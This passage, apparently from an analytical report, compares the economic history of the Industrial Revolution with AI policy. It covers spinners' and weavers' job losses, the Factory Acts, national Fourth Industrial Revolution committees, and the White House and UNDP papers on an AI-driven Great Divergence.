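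Population growth, which used to push wages down, probably mattered more. Crafts estimates that in earlier centuries, population growth as fast as that of 1770 to 1820 would have cut real wages by about a quarter.

### The hand-spinners

A family's income could fall even while the average wage rose. Before the Industrial Revolution, many women and children spun wool, cotton or flax at home, often in the seasons when farms had no work for them. In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, Benjamin Schneider estimates that about 700,000 people in Britain, or 8 per cent of the population, did this work around 1770. The trade employed nearly one in six women and children, and machines eliminated it in a little over fifty years, according to Schneider's 2026 article in *Past & Present*, quoted in Sarah O'Connor's *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* in the Financial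 Times.

Output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. In 1851, less than 1 per cent of the population worked in factory jobs that the spinning machines had directly created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider concludes that about 7.5 per cent of the population would have had to find another kind of work.

Nobody collected unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources. The writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770 and found women spinning in more than half of the places for which he recorded women's work. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief asked parishes what work women could get. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work and another 14 per cent reported none. Some blamed the loss of spinning, though the commission hadn't asked about it.

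Schneider also compared the same places at both dates. In Young's time, more than 40 per cent of them had spinning and only one was short of work for women. By the 1830s none reported spinning, and half had little or irregular work.

This is good evidence that spinning disappeared and that many women had too little work afterwards. It is weaker evidence about how many women lost work to the machines, since it counts parishes rather than women. The population had also grown quickly, so a parish that reported little work for women in 1834 may have had more women looking for it. Parishes answering a commission on poor relief may also have had reasons to stress hardship.

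A loss like this may not show up at all in the average wage. Suppose a village has 90 labourers who earn 10 shillings a week and 10 spinners who earn 3. The average wage is 9.3 shillings. If a factory elsewhere puts all the spinners out of work, the average rises to 10 shillings because it includes only people who still earn wages, although the village earns 30 shillings less each week.

The damage also varied between families. An earlier version of the research, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), found that the damage probably depended on who lived in the household and what other work was available in the district. A labourer with a steady job and no daughters at home may have noticed only that cloth was cheaper, while a widow who supported herself by spinning could lose nearly everything.

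Other trades shrank much less painfully. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study that used more than 170 million census records from 1851 to 1911 to follow English bootmaking as it mechanized. About 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones appeared, but few working bootmakers lost their jobs. The craft declined mainly because young men stopped entering it.

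A trade can disappear through retirement with little disruption if the decline takes a working lifetime and young people can find other work. Spinning declined over a similar number of years, but its workers did not have as many new jobs to move into. Whether customer service workers replaced by AI will fare more like bootmakers or spinners depends partly on how fast companies stop needing them and partly on what other jobs are available nearby.

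### The weavers and the direction of technology

In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, the economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) base a policy for AI on the experience of handloom weavers, the next trade to suffer. Spinning machines made yarn cheap, which led to a boom in hand weaving at home. Then factory owners began to use power looms. Handloom weavers' average pay fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820.

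David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book arguing that it could. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed his mind.

Their explanation depends on the difference between what the average worker produces and what one more worker would add. Suppose ten handloom weavers make 100 yards of cloth a day and an eleventh would add 10. A factory makes the same 100 yards with two machine attendants, and a third would add only 2. Output per worker has risen from 10 yards to 50, yet the owner has much less reason to hire anyone or raise pay. Wages rise with productivity only if the new technology also creates tasks for people, or if other industries expand enough to hire them. Acemoglu and Johnson say this happened after about 1850, when railways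 and heavy industry needed designers, repairers and clerks.

They add that workers need power to get a share of the gains. Before 1832 fewer than one man in ten could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. They also draw on the historian E. P. Thompson, who stressed losses that do not appear in wage data, such as a weaver's freedom to decide when to work.

Acemoglu and Johnson therefore want companies and governments to steer AI towards helping people do new or harder tasks, and away from replacing or monitoring them. As an example, their colleague David Autor cites a study in Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* in which health workers with no experience of lung ultrasound used an AI tool to obtain high-quality scans. Korinek objects in the same article that an AI able to do any cognitive task might leave few such roles for people.

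The weavers are a less convincing case for steering technology than Acemoglu and Johnson suggest, because most of the fall in pay came before the power loom had spread. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, or roughly one for every 17 handloom weavers. Pay fell by 141 pence between 1806 and 1820, but by only 24 pence in the 1820s, when the machines came into much wider use. Meanwhile the number of handloom weavers grew from 184,000 to 240,000. The work was easy to learn, former spinners were among those who had taken it up, and the district offered few other jobs.

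Overcrowding in the weavers' trade seems to have caused much of the fall in their wages, so banning power looms in 1813 would probably not have prevented it. This makes the case for creating other jobs and helping weavers move to them stronger than the case for changing the design of the loom.

Allen accepts that the pause happened, but his model supports almost the opposite policy on wages. In that model, wages could not have kept up with output, because higher profits paid for the investment that eventually raised wages. A government that forced up wages in 1820 would have slowed the recovery. The argument is weaker for AI today, because large technology companies can borrow from savers around the world and don't need low wages at home to finance a data centre.

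### Reassurance and its limits

Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, found the familiar lags before steam, electricity and computers raised productivity, but denied that the Industrial Revolution is a template for a technology that badly damages living standards. Wages grew slowly mainly because productivity grew slowly, as the growth accounts for those years also suggest. New occupations appeared as old ones shrank, and lower-middle-class families rose from 8.6 to 15.4 per cent of all families between 1798 and 1846.

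Crafts thought governments should help workers adjust. The University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021) recommends policies that make it cheaper and easier for people to move to new jobs. Crafts also acknowledged that mechanization devastated the handloom weavers.

If British wages stagnated during the Industrial Revolution because productivity grew slowly, then that period cannot show what happens to wages when productivity grows fast. Britain before 1840 did not experience the kind of rapid transformation that some people expect from AI within ten years. Its wage record would therefore not be a warning about such a transformation, though this would not guarantee that wages will rise.

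In December 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, published *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*. The paper argues that the story of stagnant wages is at best contested and gives legislators a false reason to slow AI. It attributes any stagnation to debt from the Napoleonic Wars, poor harvests and slow productivity growth, and says there was too little new output for either workers or owners to capture.

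These are reasonable points, and the figure for productivity growth matches Crafts's. But explaining why wages rose slowly doesn't refute that they did. ITIF's complaint that the pause is named after Engels is irrelevant, since the wage figures come from Feinstein and Allen.

ITIF also assumes that people who believe in the pause want to slow or stop AI, but Acemoglu and Johnson want to change what companies use it for. James Pethokoukis, whose newspaper column ITIF criticises, is a technology enthusiast who fears that AI could bring a similar pause and that politicians would respond by holding back innovation.

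In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a November commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Rikki Schlott (2026) draws the simplest lesson, that technology makes lives better. Over two centuries that is plainly right. But Joel Mokyr and colleagues, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, note that by many estimates wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity, which was too long for someone who lost a trade in 1800 to wait.

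In a June 2026 Financial Times column, O'Connor questioned using these series to predict how AI will affect workers. The data are patchy, she wrote, and Britain then had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state, so there is little reason to expect wages to behave the same way now. She also thought the averages left out much of what people fought over, including health, working hours and child labour.

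O'Connor is right about the average wage, since four respectable estimates all differ. Some narrower findings are much firmer. Nobody in this dispute denies that handloom weavers' pay collapsed or that hand-spinning disappeared, so a government can learn from those cases before the average is settled. Her point about institutions also gives some support to Acemoglu and Johnson, because if unions and the welfare state make a new pause unlikely, weakening them would make one more likely.

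### From the first mills to the factory inspectors

Richard Arkwright opened his cotton mill in 1771, and Britain had no salaried factory inspectors until 1833. People who want early rules for AI can cite that 62-year gap as a warning, while those who prefer to wait can answer that Parliament needed the time to learn what rules would work.

Parliament had legislated much earlier. According to the UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation*, some 20,000 apprentices worked in cotton mills in 1800, many of them orphans whom the poor relief authorities had sent far from home. The Health and Morals of Apprentices Act of 1802 was meant to protect them. It relied on local magistrates to appoint visitors to inspect the mills, but Joanna Innes, in *Origins of the Factory Acts*, describes how appointments declined, visitors rarely reported and owners stopped registering their mills. A House of Lords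 committee documented the failure in 1819.

The 1833 Act banned children under nine from most textile factories, limited those under thirteen to eight hours a day and required two hours of schooling. It also had the national government appoint inspectors, so that local mill owners would have less influence over them. EBSCO's *Factory Act* explains that the inspectors had the right to enter any factory. But the law exempted some textile factories, and many employers found ways around it. An 1844 Act required employers to fence off dangerous machinery.

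The years between 1802 and 1819 support the case for learning from experience. Parliament learned from the failure of the 1802 Act that unpaid visitors do not enforce a law, and it would not have learned this by waiting. Innes adds that the Act helped later reformers, who could argue that Parliament had already accepted the principle of regulating factories and only had to decide how far to go.

The delay from 1819 to 1833 is harder to excuse. Parliament already knew that enforcement had failed. Later inquiries added evidence of cruelty to children, but the main obstacle seems to have been political. Inspectors came only after the Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote, and even then the government agreed to the new law reluctantly. By that time few children under nine still worked in factories, so the age limit mostly banned a practice that was already ending.

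Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* argues that slow change used to give regulators time to catch up and that AI may not. It cites the slow spread of the spindle, as Schwab did, but we can learn little from that about British mills, where regulators had decades to act and mostly did not. Brookings also advises governments to regulate a technology's effects rather than the technology itself. The factory laws regulated both how owners used their mills, by limiting hours, and the machines themselves, by requiring fencing.

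The Factory Acts best support an approach to AI regulation that sets up inspection early, with paid staff and a right of access, and adds detailed limits as inspectors learn what goes wrong. This approach works for harms that people can see and correct, such as long hours or unsafe machines. It is much less useful for a harm that could be irreversible the first time it happens, because there may be no chance to learn from a failed law.

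The Factory Acts also did nothing for people the machines had put out of work. One writer had proposed taxing spinning machines as early as 1780, but the hand-spinners' trade was gone by the time the inspectors arrived.

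## Case studies of governments that adopted the Fourth Industrial Revolution

Germany, Denmark, South Korea and South Africa all set up official bodies to prepare for a fourth industrial revolution. These bodies' actions are better evidence of the label's influence than speeches are, but only where the governments would have acted differently without the label.

### Germany's Industrie 4.0

Germany had its own account of a fourth industrial revolution four years before Schwab wrote his. Three men launched the term "Industrie 4.0" at the Hannover trade fair in April 2011: Henning Kagermann, a former head of the software company SAP, Wolfgang Wahlster, a professor of artificial intelligence, and Wolf-Dieter Lukas, a senior official in the research ministry. They listed much the same three earlier revolutions as Schwab later did, and expected the fourth to come from connecting machines, warehouses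 and products over the internet. A half-finished product would carry a transponder that sent its position and progress to the machines, so a factory could make a single customised item to order.

Some of this was already routine at large carmakers, which gave each chassis its own barcode and fitted the options its buyer had chosen. Although Wahlster was an AI researcher, AI was only one part, and most of the plan concerned sensors, networks and robots.

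Economic worries seem to have mattered at least as much as new technology. After the 2008 financial crisis, consultants used rankings to warn rich industrial countries about competition from Asia. In January 2011 the World Economic Forum started three initiatives on manufacturing, whose participants included managers from Volkswagen, Bosch, Daimler and Siemens. Germany's Industrie 4.0 appeared three months later. Siegfried Russwurm of Siemens belonged to the Forum's group and later became a spokesman for the German programme. The idea may therefore have gone from Davos to Hannover before it returned to Davos as Schwab's theme in 2016. But the Germans had probably started work on their programme before the Forum's meeting, since three months is a short time to invent a national programme.

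German business associations jointly founded the Plattform Industrie 4.0 in 2013, and it moved to the economics and research ministries in 2015. According to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Die Chancen von Industrie 4.0* (2016), participating companies included ABB, Festo and Deutsche Telekom.

Chancellor Angela Merkel told the Davos meeting in 2015 that industry had to combine the internet with production quickly, or the leading digital companies would take over manufacturing. Schroeder cites this speech in *Germany's Industrie 4.0 Strategy* and thinks the German state had not pushed any other idea about growth as hard in recent years, or tied one as closely to both employers and unions.

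Forecasts of the gains were optimistic. A 2014 study for Bitkom, the association of German digital companies, predicted 78 billion euros of extra output by 2025 in six industries, which it extrapolated to 267.5 billion for the whole economy. A year later, a comparison of such studies for the economics ministry found that the cost of the new equipment would probably cancel out the growth. The target date was also slipping, and *Gesellschaftswissenschaftliche Perspektiven auf Industrie 4.0* notes that forecasters in 2016 expected Germany to reach the programme's economic goal in 2025 at the earliest.

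### Denmark's Disruption Council

Denmark's government followed the World Economic Forum's lead, according to *Fourth Industrial Revolution*, a Daily Maverick opinion piece by Kasper Schiølin of Harvard University and Jeremy Baskin of the University of Melbourne that compares Denmark with South Africa. The prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, set up a "Disruption Council" in response to Schwab's call, with encouragement from the head of Singularity University, a Silicon Valley training company. An opposition politician who had joined the Forum's Young Global Leaders started a separate commission, named after Apple's voice assistant Siri. Denmark also opened an embassy to the technology industry in Silicon Valley and agreed to support the Forum's centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco.

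Schiølin calls the thinking behind such steps "future essentialism", the presentation of one future as inevitable. Vicente and Dias-Trindade (2021), in *Reframing sociotechnical imaginaries*, apply the term to the Forum's whole account of the Fourth Industrial Revolution. *Digital Futures in an Ageing Society* warns that once people regard one future as certain, they ignore or dismiss other possible futures.

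The council's founding booklet, the Danish Government's *Forlæns ind i fremtiden* (2017, roughly "Facing forwards into the future"), partly fits Schiølin's description. It tells readers that change is the only certainty and makes each citizen responsible for keeping up. But it puts little weight on the label "the fourth industrial revolution". It says that some people use that name for the new trends and others call them "disruption", and that Denmark faces great changes whatever the name. Its example of an earlier disruption is the combine harvester. It lists AI as one of ten technologies, along with blockchain, 3D printing and self-driving cars.

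The booklet also asked the council where the coming changes would be greater than before, and where they would resemble something Denmark had already been through. The council's 29 members, who included the heads of Lego, Maersk and Microsoft's Danish branch, several union leaders and a comedian, spent almost two years on such questions. The Danish Government's *Prepared for the future of work* (2019) reports that they did not think technology would force Denmark to take "a whole new direction", and that their 15 objectives were "not necessarily new".

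The report's financial annex shows how the government planned to spend money on work related to the council and adds up the figures for 2019 to 2022.

| Purpose | Million kroner | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on business and entrepreneurship | 7,440 | 58% |
| Agreement on vocational education | 2,322 | 18% |
| Agreement on adult and continuing training | 1,437 | 11% |
| New initiatives based on the council's work | 686 | 5% |
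| Everything else | 973 | 8% |

The largest item included a reform of border trade duties and a package for tourism and rural areas, which have little to do with a technological revolution. The national AI strategy, which belongs to the 5 per cent, got 7.5 million kroner a year. That is about 0.2 per cent of the total, or less than half a per cent counting all the money set aside for it under a related reform.

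The council may also have influenced the larger agreements, but probably not much. On adult training, for example, its secretariat, Disruptionrådet (2018), reports that members discussed and commented on proposals from an existing expert group before the government, employers and unions reached their deal. Denmark has settled labour questions through such three-way talks for more than a century.

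Denmark changed government in 2019. That November the new minister for higher education, Halsboe-Jørgensen (2019), told parliament that she had stopped 127.5 million kroner of spending from the "disruption reserve". The money would have paid for two of the council's new initiatives, programmes for the most talented students and a panel on future skills. She used it to improve the training of childcare workers instead, because she wanted good basic courses before elite ones. When asked what this meant for technology policy, her ministry replied that the government was still working on new technology in many fields (Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet, 2019).

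### South Korea's presidential committee

In 2017, South Korean President Moon Jae-in's government set up the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution. AI became more prominent in each later term of the committee. By the third term, it had 20 private members and 6 from the government, with more AI experts than before, according to Bu's *4th Industrial Revolution Committee 3rd Term Launches*. Officials described the fourth-term committee as a "control tower" for national data policy that would also bring AI to the public, according to Asia Economy's *Launch of the 4th Industrial Revolution Committee 4th Term*. The meaning of "Fourth Industrial Revolution" thus moved towards data and AI, much as Moll found that the list of the revolution's technologies changes with the news.

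In 2020 the committee assessed its own first two terms, as reported in Bu's *4th Committee Strengthens Government Policy Recommendation Function*. It took credit for building the public agreement that led to amendments to the country's three main data laws. The amendments made it easier for companies to use personal data after removing identifying details. The committee also admitted failures, including its handling of the dispute over Tada, a van-hailing service that taxi drivers wanted shut down. In the same year, the National Assembly passed a law that in effect ended the service.

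These two cases suggest that the committee could help when the government and business already wanted much the same thing, but could do little when a new company threatened an established trade. The committee may also overstate its role in the data laws, since the credit comes from its own account. Companies had an interest in those amendments and would presumably have pressed for them without a committee.

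Moon's successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, took office in 2022, and within months his government decided to abolish the committee, as Kim reports in *Moon Administration's 4th Industrial Revolution Committee Abolished After 5 Years*. The decision is weak evidence that the idea had failed, because Yoon's government was cutting or merging 246 of its 636 committees and reorganising 13 of the 20 that reported to the president, according to Asia Economy's *65% of Presidential Committees Integrated or Abolished*.

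Seven weeks after the abolition plan, Yoon opened a Digital Platform Government Committee. Asia Economy's *President Yoon's Direct Digital Platform Government Committee Launches Today* describes a familiar mix of several ministers and 19 private members, experts in fields such as AI, data and public administration. The committee had a narrower purpose, mainly to digitise the state. The new government evidently did not want its predecessor's label but still wanted ministers and outside experts to meet.

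### South Africa's presidential commission

The African National Congress, South Africa's governing party, resolved at its 2017 congress to take an active part in the "shift towards the Fourth Industrial Revolution". President Cyril Ramaphosa then set up and chaired a 30-member commission, and the government agreed to fund a centre in Pretoria with the World Economic Forum. Moll names Tshilidzi Marwala, an engineer who ran the University of Johannesburg, as the Fourth Industrial Revolution's leading South African advocate.

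The clearest sign of copying is in South Africa. The commission's concept note, quoted by Schiølin and Baskin, describes a fundamental change in "the way we live, work and relate to each other". Schwab had written of a revolution "fundamentally changing the way we live, work, and relate to one another". The note also treats the revolution as something the world already recognised, so its writers did not have to show that it was happening in South Africa.

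Schiølin and Baskin object that one template can hardly suit both countries. South Africa has about ten times Denmark's population and roughly the same output, with far greater inequality and weaker public services. The Forum still ranked both on its index of readiness for "the future of production". On the part that measures what drives production, Denmark scored 7.20 and South Africa 5.02. Much of the index came from surveys of executives, a weakness it shares with the Forum's jobs forecast. A country can therefore rise in the ranking by persuading managers that it is doing what they want. The Forum advised countries in South Africa's group to use the private sector more actively and make rules for new technologies friendlier.

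This is a good criticism of the index, but a low score does not force a government to follow the index. Schiølin and Baskin wrote soon after the commission began, too early to know whether the ranking had changed any decisions.

### A banner for many ministries

Officials defended these bodies mainly as a way to get ministries, companies and unions working on the same problem. In an answer published by the Danish parliament, a minister praised the Disruption Council for taking on large questions that spanned several policy areas. In South Korea, the opinion piece *Expand — not dismantle — the committee* argued that a single ministry could solve almost nothing in the new era. It called for the president to chair the committee personally and give it powers equal to those of an administrative agency, which implies that the committee lacked such powers.

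The vagueness of the Fourth Industrial Revolution frustrates historians, but it may help ministries cooperate. A ministry of education and a ministry of industry may both be willing to prepare for the revolution when neither would join a plan the other had written. Schroeder's account of German employers and unions cooperating on Industrie 4.0 gives this some support.

This is an argument for having some shared project, but governments had others to choose from. Denmark already had its three-way talks, and South Korea replaced one committee with another under a different name. The Fourth Industrial Revolution label was probably most useful in countries without a habit of cooperation, but Denmark and Germany are poor places to test that because both already had one.

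### New priorities or new names

The United States and China adopted similar policies without presenting them as part of a numbered industrial revolution. The United States announced a second Advanced Manufacturing Partnership, and China announced "Made in China 2025". *Industry 4.0 (2020)*, a comparison of German, American, Chinese, South Korean and Japanese strategies, hypothesizes that the other four countries were responding to China's challenge to their lead in technology. China's own plan presumably came from wanting to catch up. In both cases rivalry was a strong motive, and a government with that motive would have looked for some industrial strategy whatever story was popular at Davos.

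Denmark's Disruption Council started from much the same premises as Danish futurists had half a century earlier. Skov Andersen (2022), in *Vi forlænger vore hjerner med datamaskiner*, studied these futurists of the late 1960s, who thought that industrial society was giving way to one based on knowledge. In 1968 they sent every member of parliament a report arguing that changes were becoming larger and more frequent, so ordinary planning was no longer enough. They worried about falling behind the United States and recommended constant innovation.

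Skov Andersen calls this a "politics of necessity", in which the forecast is fixed and only society's adaptation to it is open to debate. That is close to Schiølin's complaint, but the long history weakens the case for blaming Davos. If Danish leaders had been making this argument since 1968 under another name, they would probably have made it in 2017 without Schwab. His scheme may still have affected the timing, because heads of government had all heard the idea in the same week, which made it easy to act on.

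The budget supports the same conclusion. If all the spending that the Danish government called new and based on the council's work depended on the label, the label affected about 5 per cent of the listed money. The true figure is probably lower, since the government might well have funded an AI strategy or digital skills anyway. It could be higher if the council made the big agreements easier to reach, although this does not seem to be true of the agreement on adult training.

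The label's effect on spending therefore looks small in Denmark, the only one of these countries with accounts this detailed. It probably had more effect on which committees existed, who sat on them and what they discussed. Those effects can matter later, because people who meet on a committee may go on to write laws, but they are also easy for a new government to undo.

### Business interests and rules

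In *Repudiating the Fourth Industrial Revolution Discourse*, Alexander Trauth-Goik used discourse analysis, which examines what a text emphasises and takes for granted, to look for the interests behind the label in high-level strategies from national governments and intergovernmental bodies. These strategies leaned towards business, and paid more attention to helping companies adapt to new technology than to helping society do so.

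The method can detect a lean towards industry, but it cannot establish that the Fourth Industrial Revolution label produced it, because industrial strategies usually concern industry. A fair test would compare strategies that mention the Fourth Industrial Revolution with strategies from the same governments that do not. In Denmark, business got most of the money, but vocational education and adult training got 29 per cent, and the unions had seats on the council. The centre-right government wanted lighter burdens on companies in any case.

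The Danish booklet called for laws to stay a step ahead of technology. The government made room for new businesses and tightened some controls on them. It funded work on rules that would let companies try new business models, and the tax authority made an agreement with the rental platform Airbnb. The government also gave competition officials 10 million kroner a year to watch digital platforms more closely and planned a Data Ethics Council. Future essentialism describes the booklet's language better than it describes these measures, several of which were meant to influence how companies used the technology.

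In South Korea, lawmakers loosened the rules on data and tightened those on van-hailing in the same year, so adopting the Fourth Industrial Revolution label did not consistently lead to looser or stricter regulation. Neither South Korea nor Denmark offers a clear example of officials postponing a rule on AI because they thought a revolution was under way. But there was not much to postpone, because AI was a small part of the Danish programme and few governments were writing laws on it yet.

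## AI policy documents that argue from the Industrial Revolution

Governments that set up committees on the Fourth Industrial Revolution before 2020 mostly treated AI as one of many technologies. More recent policy documents focus on AI and often compare it directly with the Industrial Revolution, rather than with a numbered revolution such as the Fourth. Many stress that the first countries to industrialize became much richer than the rest. Historians call the gap that widened from about 1800 the Great Divergence.

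### The White House's question

In January 2026 the White House published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a paper by the president's Council of Economic Advisers. It begins with the centuries in which most economies grew at a similarly slow rate, then describes how the industrializing countries pulled ahead. The Council asks whether a second Great Divergence would follow if AI turned out to be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution.

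The paper never answers the question. Its next sentence says the future is uncertain and turns to what economists can measure today. The conclusion drops the "if" and describes an AI revolution "with its parallels to the Industrial Revolution" that could greatly raise the output of countries that embrace it.

The Council also mostly leaves out artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the intellectual work people do, though it accepts that such AI would bring "absolutely explosive growth" and a very different world. Leaving it out is reasonable in a paper about current data, but it is the case that best fits the paper's opening comparison.

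### Nine estimates of AI's effect on output

The Council collects nine estimates of AI's effect on output, and says they range from 1 per cent to more than 45 per cent. They come from Daron Acemoglu, the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania, the consultancies Oxford Economics, McKinsey and PricewaterhouseCoopers, the bank Goldman Sachs, research teams led by Cristian Alonso and by Iñaki Aldasoro, and Robin Hanson's 2001 model of an economy in which machines can do every job. The last column of the table below converts each estimate that has a date into average extra growth a year.

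| Forecaster | Rise in output | Time | Extra growth a year, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9–1.6% | 10 years | 0.1–0.2 |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5% | 10 years | 0.1 |
| Oxford Economics | 1.8–4% | 8 years | 0.2–0.5 |
| McKinsey | 2.4–4.1% | Long run | – |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% | 10 years | 0.7 |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 1–15% | 10 years | 0.1–1.4 |
| Alonso and colleagues | 4.7–19.5% | Long run | – |
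| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20–45% | 10 years | 1.8–3.8 |
| Hanson | At least 45% every year | – | – |

Hanson's figure is an annual growth rate, while the others measure how much larger AI would make the economy in total. If AI makes an economy 45 per cent larger after a decade, it has added about 3.8 points a year to growth, whereas an economy that grows by 45 per cent a year is about 41 times larger after a decade. The Council mentions the difference in a note under its table, but combines the two measures in the range it gives in its text. Hanson's figure also assumes the kind of AI that the Council said it would mostly leave out.

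Most of the other estimates of AI's effect on growth are too small to imply a second Great Divergence. The Council says that the past 25 years brought a "great convergence", in which many developing countries grew faster than the richest ones. Suppose a poorer country grows by 4 per cent a year and gets nothing from AI, while the United States would grow by 2 per cent without it. Under Goldman Sachs's estimate, AI would raise American growth to 2.7 per cent, and the poorer country would keep catching up. Among the dated estimates, only the upper part of Aldasoro's range implies a reversal of the convergence.

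The Council also cites an estimate that information technology raised American output by about 14 per cent. Five of the eight estimates other than Hanson's are entirely below that figure. The spread of computers and the internet also coincided with the great convergence. The comparison is a little unfair to AI, because computers had decades to produce that gain and most of these forecasts cover only ten years. Even so, the estimates suggest that AI's effect will be closer to that of computers than to that of the Industrial Revolution.

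The study by Alonso's team is the only one in the table whose title asks about a great divergence. Its high figure for the United States depends on AI replacing mainly unskilled workers. But a chart in the slides by Schellekens (2025), in *The Next Great Divergence*, indicates that AI will change knowledge and communication jobs most and leave manual jobs largely unaffected. If AI also replaces jobs in this pattern, the condition for Alonso's divergence is not met.

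The Council thinks recent spending on AI already seems to rule out the lowest estimates. In the first half of 2025, AI-related investment raised American output at an annual rate of 1.3 per cent, which reminded its economists of the scale of railway building. However, a data centre adds to output while it is being built, whether or not anyone later finds a profitable use for it. Acemoglu's low estimate is about AI's effect on the economy over a decade, so half a year of construction cannot refute it.

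### Leading in what?

The Council compares countries on investment, performance and adoption, and concludes that the United States generally comes first, China second and the European Union third. The American lead is clearest in private investment. In 2024, American companies invested $109 billion in AI, about twelve times the $9 billion invested by Chinese companies. But the Chinese state may have spent $56 billion in 2025. Including that spending cuts the ratio to less than two to one, although this comparison mixes different years and leaves out American public spending.

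The lead in performance is much smaller. Seven countries have a model among the world's top 200, and Israel, the last of the seven, is only 11 months behind the United States.

The Council begins its discussion of adoption with the American share of the world's computing capacity for AI, about 74 per cent. The underlying data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and owning computers is different from using AI. The United States accounts for only 19 per cent of visits to ChatGPT, and Israel and Singapore use Anthropic's Claude most per person. Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, and low-income countries for less than 1 per cent, partly because many people there lack electricity.

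These figures suggest that the poorest countries are most at risk of falling behind, while the United States, China and Europe are all using AI. Yet the Council describes a contest among the leaders. It credits the faster growth of the members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, to their "forward-looking view of AI". It measured that growth from late 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, before Qatar joined in January 2026.

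### Policies older than the argument

The Council ends with a list of the Trump administration's policies. A tax law of July 2025 lets companies immediately deduct the full cost of data-centre equipment. In a trade deal, the European Union committed to buying $40 billion of American AI chips. Executive orders sped up permits for data centres and sought to reduce barriers created by state governments. Other measures aim to increase the energy supply.

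All of these policies came before the paper, so its comparison with the Industrial Revolution cannot have caused them. The paper might have included the same list if it had compared AI with the internet, since cheap power and quick permits help any industry that needs large data centers. The Great Divergence mainly adds a reason to hurry, because a country that fell behind in the nineteenth century could stay behind for a very long time.

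The Council expects deregulation to add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points a year to growth for two decades, but this forecast covers deregulation across the whole economy and has little to do with AI in particular. The paper also does not consider any harm that rules on AI might prevent.

### Coal, cotton and coercion

The Council cites *The Great Divergence*, a 2000 book by the American historian Kenneth Pomeranz, as evidence that industrializing countries pulled ahead, but it leaves out his explanation. Pomeranz argues that the most advanced parts of China and Europe grew in similar ways until almost 1800, and that Europe's own inventions and institutions could not have produced the nineteenth-century transformation without overseas resources.

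Food, fuel, cloth and timber all came from the land, and both regions were running short of it. Britain escaped this shortage partly by using coal, which by luck lay close to its customers and skilled craftsmen. Around 1820, coal provided as much energy as roughly 15 to 21 million acres of woodland could have. China's largest deposits were hundreds of miles from its richest region, the Yangzi delta. Poor ventilation was a bigger problem in those mines than flooding, so their owners had less use for a steam pump.

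The Americas provided the rest of the relief. Replacing the American cotton Britain imported in 1830 with wool would have required over 23 million acres for sheep, more than all of Britain's pasture and cropland. Enslaved people grew that cotton, and Pomeranz includes "the fruits of overseas coercion" in his explanation.

Someone who applied this explanation to AI would ask which scarce resources limit the technology and who controls them. The Council's paper comes closest to this when it discusses electricity and gallium, a metal used in chips. By 2030, data centres could need more than a tenth of today's world supply of gallium. But the Council does not connect these shortages with Pomeranz. His account also does not support the idea that a country gets ahead by regulating less, since he found that land markets were, if anything, freer in China than in western Europe.

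Other historians dispute parts of this account. In newer estimates of national income, the divergence occurs in the eighteenth century and results partly from a long decline in Chinese output per person, which could have happened without British machines.

### The same history from the other side

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) had published its own warning of a new divergence seven weeks earlier. The London School of Economics's *New report from UNDP* (2025) names Michael Muthukrishna, a professor there, as the warning's principal author. In UNDP's later summary, *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), its staff write that there was "almost no income gap" between regions in 1800 and that industrialized countries were far richer by 1900. If the newer income estimates are right, the gap had already opened by 1800.

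UNDP expects AI to widen the gap between countries in two ways. Rich countries have the electricity, data and skills to gain from AI. Poorer countries have less money to retrain workers and fewer officials able to check foreign AI systems. Schellekens, the agency's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, calls the first difference the capability gap and the second the vulnerability gap. In Asia and the Pacific, average income in the richest country is about 200 times that in the poorest, and fewer than one in five rural residents can use basic spreadsheet functions.

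This evidence shows that countries are starting from very different places, but not that AI will push them further apart. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) puts more than half of the world's AI users in Asia and the Pacific, and estimates that AI could add about 2 percentage points to annual growth there. The Council notes that many developing countries skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones, and something similar could happen with AI.

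The best historical support for UNDP's worry is research by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, which Schellekens includes in his slides. They distinguish how long a country waits for a new technology from how much its people use it after it arrives. Over two centuries the waits became shorter, but the gap in use between rich and poor countries grew. For example, a country might get its first tractors just ten years after the United States but still have only one for every thousand farmers a generation later. If AI follows this pattern, the number of countries where people can open a chatbot will be a poor measure of who benefits.

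UNDP's advice follows from this better than the White House's list follows from Pomeranz. It recommends that governments invest in people's skills first, citing One Laptop per Child, which gave computers to schools whose teachers often had no training in using them. It also recommends that neighbouring countries share computing power and data, and that each country's plan match its starting point. Countries with poor internet connections, for example, might begin with AI that works offline on basic phones. Muthukrishna summed up the approach at the launch as "people first", according to Fortune (2025).

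UNDP held this view before the recent advances in AI. Its 2019 chapter *Technology's potential for divergence and convergence* used the Great Divergence to warn that new technology could increase inequality. The White House and UNDP both start from the claim that early industrializers pulled ahead. The White House advises the leading country to stay in front and UNDP advises poorer countries to catch up, but the history doesn't establish which aim is better.

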